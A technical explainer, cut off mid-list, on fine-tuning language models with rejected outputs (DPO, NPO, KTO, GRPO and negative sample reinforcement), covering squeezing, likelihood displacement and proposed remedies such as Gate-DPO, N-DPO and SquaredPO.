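# Training language models on rejected outputs: NPO, KTO, negative sample reinforcement and related methods

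## What it means to learn from rejected outputs

Fine-tuning adjusts an already trained language model toward the behaviour researchers want. Most fine-tuning methods raise the probability of good example outputs. A smaller group lowers the probability of bad ones, such as a wrong answer to a maths problem, a reply that a user disliked, or a passage of private text. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this negative learning. It occurs in machine unlearning, which removes particular content from a model; preference optimisation, which fits a model to human judgements; and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores on its own attempts.

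A *negative sample* is an output labeled as wrong, undesirable or to be forgotten. *Negative-only* methods train a model only by lowering the probability of negative samples. *Negative-weighted* methods use both good and bad outputs but set the weight of the bad ones separately.

### Probability, and what supervised fine-tuning leaves out

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and draws the next token from them. The probability of a whole output $y$ given a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

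$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ all the tokens before it. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. Such products become tiny over hundreds of tokens, so researchers add the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead, measured in nats. The three-token answer has a log-probability of about −1.02 nats. Researchers call the model, viewed as this distribution over outputs, a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning.

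Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to make approved outputs more likely by minimising the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y^+$ is the approved output. The training data contains no outputs labelled as mistakes. Because the probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of the approved token lowers the combined probability of all other tokens, but the loss has no term that separates a fatal error from a harmless paraphrase. For example, if a model often drops minus signs, SFT does not specifically penalise that error.

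The obvious way to train against an unwanted output $y^-$ is to flip the sign of the SFT loss and minimise $\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$. Wang and colleagues point to two problems with this. The loss has no lower bound, since a log-probability can fall toward minus infinity, and it doesn't specify what the model should produce instead. SFT has neither problem, because its loss cannot fall below zero and the approved output is its target.

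### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Before DPO, developers usually used rejected outputs in training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two outputs, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which one they choose. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to produce outputs with higher predicted reward. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence between the two, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

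Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut. The best policy under the RLHF objective has a closed form: take the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, and multiply the probability of each output by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, then rescale so that everything sums to one. Solving this formula for $r$ expresses the reward through the policy itself, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The standard model of human choice, the Bradley-Terry model, uses only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss on pairs of outputs, with no reward model and no sampling during training:

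$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)\big]$$

$$\rho_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x), \qquad \rho_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the data set, $y_w$ is the preferred output ("win"), and $y_l$ is the rejected one ("lose"). The policy is $\pi_\theta$, and the reference model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model after SFT. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The *log-ratios* $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the log-probabilities of $y_w$ and $y_l$ under the policy minus their log-probabilities under the reference model. A log-ratio of +1 nat means that the policy gives the output about 2.7 times the probability that the reference model does.

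At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training moves the preferred output's log-ratio to +2 and the rejected output's to −3, with $\beta = 0.1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to about 0.47.

The gradient, which gives the direction of each update, makes the two halves visible. Leaving out the averaging and a constant factor, one step of training moves the parameters along

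$$\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where $\hat r$ is $\beta$ times an output's log-ratio. One half pushes the preferred output up and the other pushes the rejected output down. The factor in front weights both. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 in the example, and close to zero once the gap is wide, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly stop mattering. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this factor can make the model degenerate.

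The two halves therefore share one weight, and adjusting the downward push alone requires changing the method. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −3 for the preferred output and −8 for the rejected one give the same loss as +2 and −3, even though in the first case the preferred output has become about twenty times less likely than it was under the reference model. A fall in the probability of preferred outputs during training is called *likelihood displacement*.

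### Verifiable rewards and the GRPO advantage

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so nobody needs to compare outputs. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for this setting. Its developers sampled answers from the policy, ran a fixed check on each, and gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, while keeping the KL penalty of RLHF. They used about 30,000 prompts: school-level word problems from the GSM8K data set, harder problems from the MATH data set, and instructions with constraints that a program can test. The gains were narrow, with the 8-billion-parameter model rising from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K but only from 64.4 to 64.8 on average across all benchmarks. Later work relied on the method much more heavily. According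 to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model from a pretrained base without SFT, using only rule-based rewards for correct answers and for format.

A reward of zero is not yet a push downward. The push comes from subtracting a baseline, the reward one would expect for that prompt, which leaves a quantity called the *advantage*. Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that RLHF made standard, trains a further network of about the policy's own size to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline:

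$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. (DeepSeekMath itself took the rewards from a learned reward model; in RLVR they come from the checking program.)

If a model gives eight answers to one problem and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If seven of the eight are correct instead, each correct answer gets +0.38 and the single wrong one −2.65. GRPO thus gives each answer with the rarer outcome a larger advantage in magnitude. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard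 deviation also inflates the weight of prompts that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division partly for that reason.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Standard GRPO therefore learns from wrong answers only when the group also contains right ones. DAPO, another variant, filters out prompts on which no sampled answer succeeds, as *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from fixed rewards of +1 and −1 and splits the RLVR loss into positive sample reinforcement (PSR), which updates only on correct answers, and negative sample reinforcement (NSR), which updates only on wrong ones. NSR gives each wrong answer a fixed reward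 of −1 and subtracts no group mean, so it still pushes down the probability of each answer when all eight are wrong.

### Who sampled the data, and when

Training is *on-policy* when the outputs come from the current model, and *off-policy* when they come from an older or different one. RLVR is on-policy by design, whereas DPO normally uses a fixed set of pairs collected beforehand. Training can also be only slightly off-policy. The Tulu 3 developers generated answers and trained on them in parallel, so the policy always learned from the second-latest batch. GRPO corrects for such small lags with a ratio of new to old token probabilities, which it clips to limit the size of each update. It also has an optional KL penalty toward the reference model, which many implementations set to zero, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025).

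Sampling from the current policy matters even when a method trains only on good outputs. DeepSeekMath compared two versions of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers, keeps the correct ones and trains on them as in SFT. One version sampled all its answers from the starting model, and the other sampled them from the policy as it changed. The two did about equally well early in training, when the policy still resembled the starting model, but the on-policy version did clearly better later.

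GRPO then beat the on-policy version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning in the same experiments. GRPO penalises wrong answers, which rejection-sampling fine-tuning never does, but it also graded its answers with a reward model instead of treating all correct ones alike, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Training on the wrong answers alone, as in NSR, tests the effect of the penalty much more directly.

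### Entropy and pass@k

Lowering one output's probability must raise the probability of at least one other, and two measurements help show whether this makes the model's outputs less or more varied. The first is *entropy*, the average surprise in a distribution, $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Four equally likely next tokens give an entropy of 1.39 nats. If one of the four has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 nats. Zhu and colleagues track entropy through training as a gauge of diversity.

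*Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to evaluate Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, and reported the probabilities that a single sample solves three of the test problems: 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With one attempt at each, the expected share of these three solved is 36%. Ten attempts raise it to 63%, mostly because the second problem is then usually solved. A hundred attempts raise it to 80%, mostly because the hardest problem then has a 39% chance of being solved. Over the full set of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred.

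Computing pass@k from only $k$ samples gives noisy results, so Chen and colleagues draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones and use

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where the fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With ten samples, two of them correct, the estimate for $k=3$ is $1 - 56/120$, or 53%.

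Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves a problem on the first attempt, while pass@k for large $k$ measures how many problems it can solve given many attempts. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others scores 50% at every $k$. A model that has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt scores 30% at $k=1$ and 97% at $k=10$. Diverse samples therefore help at large $k$. Raising the sampling temperature spreads out the model's probabilities and makes its samples more diverse, and the best temperature for one mid-sized Codex model was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Training can also improve one of these measures without the other. DeepSeekMath found that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples but not pass@k, and concluded that training had mostly made correct answers more likely among those the model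 could already give.

### Three questions that sort the methods

These methods differ more than their names suggest. They differ in which labels they use, what stops them from lowering the probability of rejected outputs further, and who wrote those outputs.

| Method | Labels | What stops the downward push | Who wrote the rejected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Bad only | Nothing | The author of the text to forget |
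| NPO | Bad only | The push fades as the output falls below its probability under the reference model | The author of the text to forget |
| NSR | Bad only | The policy seldom samples an answer that has become unlikely | The current policy |
| KTO | Good and bad, unpaired | The loss flattens for outputs far below a reference point | People or models, in advance |
| DPO | Pairs of good and bad | The push fades as the gap within the pair widens | Usually the SFT model or another model, in advance |
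| GRPO | Good and bad in one group | Clipping, fresh sampling and an optional KL penalty | The current policy, or one slightly older |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | Good and bad, with extra weight on bad | Fresh sampling | The current policy |

Gradient ascent (GA), the sign flip described earlier, raises the model's prediction loss on unwanted text with no upper limit. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposed NPO as a fix, derived by removing the preferred output from the DPO loss. Weighted-REINFORCE, from Zhu and colleagues, keeps both parts of the RLVR loss but gives the negative part more weight.

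Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is a negative-weighted method, but it often appears beside NPO because their formulas are similar, and a reader could easily mistake it for a negative-only method. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains on single outputs, each labelled desirable or undesirable, and the loss has a separate weight for each label. The method does not use pairs, but it still uses good examples.

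NPO is not always negative-only either. Its loss uses only the text to forget, but *CALIBURN* (2026) observes that researchers often add a second loss on ordinary text to protect the model's general knowledge. The combined loss then uses positive examples, though none of them is a better answer to the prompt whose answer is being forgotten.

NPO and NSR are both "bad only" methods, but they serve different purposes. Researchers built NPO for unlearning, where a person may have a legal right to have data removed or a publisher may object to a memorised book. The unwanted output is often accurate, but the model should not be able to produce it. Ideally, the model would behave as if it had never been trained on the text. Retraining from scratch without the text would achieve this, but is prohibitively expensive. NSR is used for reasoning, where the unwanted output is false and a right answer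 exists. Researchers hope that probability removed from the wrong answers will move to the right one. Responding "I don't know" might count as success in unlearning, provided the model does so only for the text it should forget, but it would be a failure on a maths test.

Much of the interest in rejected outputs comes from how easy and cheap they are to collect. Writing a good answer can require an expert, but a non-expert can often recognise a bad one. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, and Ethayarajh and colleagues add that good-or-bad labels on single outputs are more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than comparisons of two outputs. In RLVR, a program checks every attempt, so labelling the failures takes almost no extra work, and on a hard problem nearly all attempts fail. In unlearning, the removal request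 already contains the negative sample, and there may be no preferred replacement.

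## Where the probability goes when an output is pushed down

When training lowers an output's probability, the model's existing probabilities largely determine which other outputs gain. The gain often goes to outputs that were already the most likely, and good answers sometimes lose probability too, even though they were not penalised.

### One step on four tokens

Researchers call the scores that a model computes for the tokens in its vocabulary *logits*. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

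$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The log-probability of a token $y$ is $z_y - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivative is $1-p_y$ with respect to the token's own logit and $-p_i$ with respect to the logit of any other token $i$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers $\log p_y$ therefore changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\,p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

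The penalised token's logit falls in proportion to one minus its probability. Every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own probability, so the logits of the most likely alternatives rise the most.

Suppose a model chooses between four tokens, A to D, and takes one step of size 1 against either A or D, from the same starting point in each case.

| Token | Probability before | Logit change, pushing down A | Probability after | Logit change, pushing down D | Probability after |
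|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.44 | +0.60 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.44 | +0.30 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.08 | +0.08 | 0.09 | +0.08 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.02 | +0.02 | 0.02 | −0.98 | 0.005 |

Pushing down A works roughly as one would hope. A loses 0.16 of probability, most of which goes to B, and C and D gain a little. Pushing down D has a stranger result, because D starts at only 0.02 and loses about 0.015, yet A gains 0.087. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C. They lose probability even though their logits rise, because A's logit rises more and only the differences between logits affect the probabilities.

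For small steps, the change in any other token's log-probability is approximately

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx \eta\,\Big(p_i + p_y - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

The sum of squares is the chance that two independent draws give the same token. It is close to one when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, and close to zero when the probability is spread over a large vocabulary. In the example it is 0.46. Another token gains only if its probability and the penalised token's probability add up to more than this sum. When D is penalised, only A gains. When A is penalised, all the others gain, because A's probability of 0.60 is above 0.46 by itself. Other tokens can lose probability even when the penalised token isn't rare. For example, pushing down B, at 0.30, raises A to 0.81 and lowers both C and D.

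Supervised fine-tuning uses the same formula with the signs reversed. It raises the approved token's logit by $\eta(1-p_y)$, which shrinks as the token becomes likely. In negative training, the downward push grows as the token becomes rare and approaches its maximum as the token's probability approaches zero. Repeating these downward steps without limit produces the collapse under gradient ascent that NPO tries to prevent.

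### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this transfer of probability to the most likely token the *squeezing effect*. They analysed a linear classifier with a softmax output, which stands in for the last layer of a language model, and proved that in this classifier any downward step on a token lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely remaining token.

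When training pushes a token's probability down, the effect on other tokens depends on the starting distribution. If it is uniform, the lost probability spreads evenly among them. If it is slightly uneven, likely tokens tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. If one token dominates, all the others decline. Probability concentrates more strongly on the likely tokens when the token being pushed down is less likely or the step is larger. The effective step size is the learning rate multiplied by the squared length of the feature vector feeding the last layer, so a modest learning rate can still produce a large effect.

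In a simulation with 50 classes, pushing down one class in a nearly flat distribution spread its probability evenly over the rest. In a distribution with several likely classes, pushing down the most likely one moved its probability to the other likely ones and left the rest almost unchanged. Pushing down a class with a probability of about 0.00001 in the same distribution sharply raised the most likely class and lowered the others, including those that had been fairly likely.

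A language model's next-token distribution is usually uneven, since only a few tokens make sense at most positions in a text. In off-policy DPO, another model or a person wrote the rejected outputs, so the model being trained tends to give them low probability. Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why DPO often works better on outputs sampled from the current model, which are likely almost by definition.

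They trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen models on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two data sets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, answers to other questions and random sentences. Under SFT, the preferred output's log-probability kept rising. Under DPO, every type of output became less likely, including the preferred one, though the rejected output's log-probability fell faster.

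The missing probability had gone to the model's top-ranked tokens. At each position in the preferred output, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of whichever token the model ranked first. The sum over the output rose from −113 to −63 nats in eight epochs (passes through the data), faster than the preferred output's rise under SFT, from −130 to −90. These top-ranked tokens need not form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the model's growing certainty in them may explain the repetitive text others have reported after preference training.

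As a remedy, they ran SFT on the rejected outputs as well as the preferred ones, so that the rejected outputs were no longer improbable when DPO began. Before DPO, the resulting model won about 47% of comparisons against a model given ordinary SFT. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude 3. After six epochs, its win rates had fallen to 67% and 54%.

The proof covers a downward push acting alone, which describes NSR or gradient ascent better than DPO, because DPO also pushes the preferred output up. Suppose both outputs in a pair are single tokens. The upward step adds $\eta(1-p_w)$ to the preferred token's logit and subtracts $\eta p_i$ from the logit of each other token $i$. The downward step has the same form, with the signs flipped and the rejected token in place of the preferred one. The probability terms cancel when the two steps are added.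 The preferred logit rises by $\eta$, the rejected logit falls by $\eta$, and the others don't change, so the preferred token's probability must rise.

Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation, which requires the two pushes to act in the same context. Longer outputs soon diverge, after which the model is predicting the next token from two different texts and the squeezing returns. But squeezing cannot be the only cause of the preferred output's falling probability, because in practice DPO also lowers the preferred token's probability when answers are a single token, where the two pushes share a context.

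### Likelihood displacement in DPO

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named likelihood displacement and tested it in a very simple experiment. They used prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement, assigned a preferred and a rejected one-token answer, briefly fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. In every setting they report, the preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 at some point in training, averaged over ten choices of prompt.

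Training can lower the probability of the preferred output, which Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement. They call it benign when the outputs that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer *Yes* to *No*, its probability for *Yes* fell from 0.99 to 0.03. This did little harm, because the gains went to variants such as a lower-case *yes*. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer *No* to *Never*, its probability for *No* fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and *Yes* was among the tokens that gained most.

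The cancellation fails here because logits cannot move independently. A model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the *hidden embedding* $h$. Each token $i$ has its own list of the same length, its *unembedding* $W_i$, and the token's logit is the inner product $\langle W_i, h\rangle$. A DPO step changes the unembeddings and also moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, from the rejected token's unembedding toward the preferred token's. This movement also raises the logit of any third token whose unembedding points in that direction, and that logit can rise more than the preferred token's.

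A made-up example with two-number embeddings shows how *Yes* can gain probability. Let *Yes* have the unembedding (1, 0), *No* (−1, 1) and *Never* (−2, 1), so that the first number stands for agreement and *Never* is a stronger disagreement than *No*. Subtracting *Never* from *No* gives (1, 0), the same vector as *Yes*. The model starts with probabilities of 0.05 for *Yes*, 0.90 for *No* and 0.05 for *Never*. Moving $h$ by half a unit in that direction, with the unembeddings fixed, changes the three logits by +0.5, −0.5 and −1. The probabilities become about 0.13, 0.84 and 0.03. The ratio of *No* to *Never* has risen, as the DPO loss requires, but *No* has lost probability to *Yes*.

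For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues' analysis adds a dependence on the hidden embeddings at every position. From it they derive a measure of how similar a pair looks to the model, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the positions of the preferred and rejected outputs. They sorted a data set by this score, trained models on groups of 512 pairs taken from different parts of the ranking, and found that the preferred outputs lost more the higher the group's score. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred outputs gained probability. Counting the edits needed to turn one output into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the losses.

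The most worrying result is that training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it refuse fewer of them. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to raise the refusal rates of two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two replies to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and the researchers used a judge model to rank refusals above non-refusals. Because the models already refused most unsafe requests, both replies were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, and in those cases a reward model picked the better one. Training lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Lowering the probability of one refusal had also lowered the probability of refusals in general, and that probability moved to harmful answers. A trade-off with helpfulness cannot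 explain the result, because the training rewarded only refusals.

The data in this experiment came from the model itself, so on-policy sampling does not prevent displacement. Training on only the most distinct pairs, the 5% with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, did prevent it, and raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding an SFT term on the preferred outputs also prevented the drop, but improved refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept. Discarding 85% of a data set is a large loss, though it matters less here because the model can generate more pairs.

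Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, reach a partly different conclusion. They prove that a DPO step raises an output's probability when the output wins more often in the data than the current policy implies. A preferred output that appears in only one pair always wins, so its probability should rise. It did in their experiment with a single pair, but with many pairs, many preferred outputs lost probability. They attribute this partly to similarity between outputs, which lets an update on one output change the probability of another. Their theorem leaves out this effect. Razin and colleagues' single-prompt results show that the effect between the preferred and rejected outputs in a single pair can be enough to lower the preferred output's probability.

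### Correct answers that fail to gain under GRPO

Reinforcement learning on checked answers avoids some of these conditions. GRPO samples from a recent version of the policy, so most of the tokens it penalises are not rare. But it gives every token in a wrong answer the same negative advantage, including tokens in sound reasoning steps.

In the earlier example of eight answers to one problem, the two correct answers each have an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones each have −0.58. Suppose a valid opening step appears in one correct answer and five wrong ones, all of equal length. The total push on its tokens is about −1.2 (1.73 − 5 × 0.58), so training makes the step less likely. This has some statistical basis, because the step led to a correct answer one time in six, compared with one in four for the whole group. With only eight samples, though, the difference could easily be chance.

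Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *ResRL* that, as a result, interference from wrong answers keeps training from raising the log-probability of correct ones. Deng and colleagues had earlier called this *lazy likelihood displacement*. Lin, Wang and colleagues argue that NSR suffers more from it than GRPO because NSR weights wrong answers more heavily.

Their analysis measures the interference by the inner product of the gradients from a correct and a wrong answer. A large inner product means that pushing the wrong answer down also pushes the correct one down. For the last layer of the model, this splits into two factors:

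$$g_1 \cdot g_2 = (\delta_1 \cdot \delta_2)\,(h_1 \cdot h_2)$$

The dots stand for inner products. For each of two tokens, $g$ is the gradient of its prediction loss with respect to the last layer's weights, $\delta$ is the gradient of the same loss with respect to the logits, and $h$ is the hidden embedding. The first factor is large when both answers use the same token. If they use different tokens $a$ and $b$ in the same context, it equals $\sum_j p_j^2 - p_a - p_b$, which is the negative of the quantity that separated winners from losers in the four-token example. The second factor is large when the model represents the two contexts similarly, so in that case squeezing can carry over from a wrong answer to a correct one.

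*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also extends the squeezing analysis to GRPO. It gives each token an influence score that identifies harmful updates before they happen. This matters because GRPO trains on new answers at every iteration and pushes different tokens by different amounts.

### Weakening the push on outputs that are already rare

The four-token example suggests that training should stop pushing an output down once it has become unlikely. DPO does this only indirectly, because its weight shrinks as the gap between the two outputs widens, regardless of how unlikely the rejected output was to begin with. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same weakness in models that process both images and text. For rejected answers that are already unlikely under the model, the shrinking weight often fails to reduce the downward gradient enough, even when the loss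 is small.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, add a gate that depends on the rejected output's current probability. One version of the gate computes $s$, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the output's tokens, and then

$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha(s-\tau)\big)$$

with $\tau = 0.10$ and $\alpha = 50$. If the typical token has a probability of 0.20, the gate is 0.99 and changes almost nothing. At 0.05 it is 0.08. The method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected output's log-ratio by $g$ inside the DPO loss, which becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta(\rho_w - g\,\rho_l))$. A second version sets $s$ to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, so that a few very unlikely tokens can trigger it.

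The gate also strengthens the upward push. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred output's log-ratio is 0 and the rejected output's is −20. At that point, DPO has reduced the weight on both pushes to $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12. A gate of 0.1 makes the effective gap much smaller, so the shared weight is still $\sigma(-0.2)$, or 0.45. The preferred output is pushed up with this full weight, and the rejected output is pushed down with a tenth of it, 0.045, which is less than half its weight under DPO.

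Mouiche and Bahi compared several methods on Pythia-410M with 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. The table gives changes in log-probability from the SFT model, in nats. The gap is between the preferred and rejected outputs.

| Method | What it changes | Gap | Preferred outputs | Unrelated outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | Trains on rejected outputs first | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
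| DPO-Shift | Scales down the rejected term for all pairs | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | Aims for a fixed gap | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | Pulls log-ratios toward fixed targets | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | Weakens the push on rare rejected outputs | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

DPO has nearly the widest gap and the worst side effects, so the gap alone is a poor basis for choosing a method. Two earlier remedies also look weaker in this test than in their original reports. *DPO-Shift* (2025) claims that its change effectively mitigates displacement, but the preferred outputs lost almost as much probability as under DPO. Extended SFT, Ren and Sutherland's remedy, did not help the preferred outputs but did reduce the damage to unrelated ones.

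Cal-DPO, which predates the gate, works almost as well. Both raise the log-probability of preferred outputs by about one nat, so gating's main advantage over Cal-DPO is that unrelated outputs lose less probability. Adding the gate to Cal-DPO raised the gain to between 1.5 and 1.6 nats. Mouiche and Bahi report that gating also reduced squeezing in three other models, two of them with 7 billion parameters, and that judges preferred the gated models' replies. The best threshold varied between models and data sets. In one combination with extended SFT, a threshold of 0.03 was so low that the gate barely activated, and the preferred outputs still lost 5.42 nats.

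### Changing the penalty

Other remedies start from the prompt term that cancels in the derivation of the DPO loss. That term carried information about the combined probability of the two outputs, which the loss does not constrain without it.

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, put a constraint back. Their method, N-DPO, adds the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2$$

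where $\bar\pi$ is an output's probability adjusted for length and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The penalty is zero when the pair's total matches the reference model's. If a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the training data says that the second is better than the first, N-DPO encourages it to move probability from the first to the second and leave the third alone.

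The method acts mainly on individual tokens. The gradient of a token's log-probability includes the factor 1/probability, so very unlikely tokens dominate the update, and the penalty raises their probabilities most when the pair's total has fallen. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Im and colleagues report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judges replies to general instructions, and more than 9% on general benchmarks. The preferred outputs' probability stayed roughly level during training.

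*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, by Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), replaces the KL penalty used to derive DPO. An f-divergence measures how much two distributions differ by applying a function $f$ to the ratio $t$ of their probabilities. KL uses $f(t) = t\log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, about 0.37. Pipano and colleagues show that the DPO loss also solves a second problem, in which the penalty covers only the outputs in the data set, so all other outputs can gain probability without penalty. If some output outside the data has a reward at least as high as those in it, which is very likely, the best solutions to this second problem cut every output in the data, including the preferred ones, to at most about 37% of its reference probability.

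They conclude that $f$ should have its minimum at $t = 1$ or above, and choose $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, is DPO with the constant $\beta$ divided by each output's probability ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the preferred output falls to half its reference probability, its effective $\beta$ doubles, which penalises the fall more heavily. With $\beta = 0.1$, a rejected output at a tenth of its reference probability contributes 2.3 to the quantity inside $\sigma$, compared with 0.23 in DPO, so the loss levels off much earlier.

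The condition on $f$ rules out one way displacement can happen, but it doesn't guarantee that the preferred output will become more probable. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, and report less displacement than with DPO, more resistance to overtraining and competitive benchmark results. Im and colleagues make a stronger claim for N-DPO, but they used different models and data.

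Luo et al., in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the loss unchanged and modify the optimiser's updates. They trace squeezing to errors that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply. Their method, logits-SAM, evaluates the gradient after a small perturbation of the output layer, which suppresses movement in those directions with little overhead. They report consistent improvements over DPO on Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B-IT.

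### Sparing what wrong answers share with right ones

All of these remedies need pairs or a reference model, or act on DPO's loss. ResRL, from Lin and colleagues, addresses the corresponding problem in RLVR by weakening the penalty on tokens in wrong answers that resemble tokens in right ones. It works within each group of sampled answers:

1. It takes the hidden states of tokens in the correct answers from the model's second-to-last layer, normalises them and subtracts their average.
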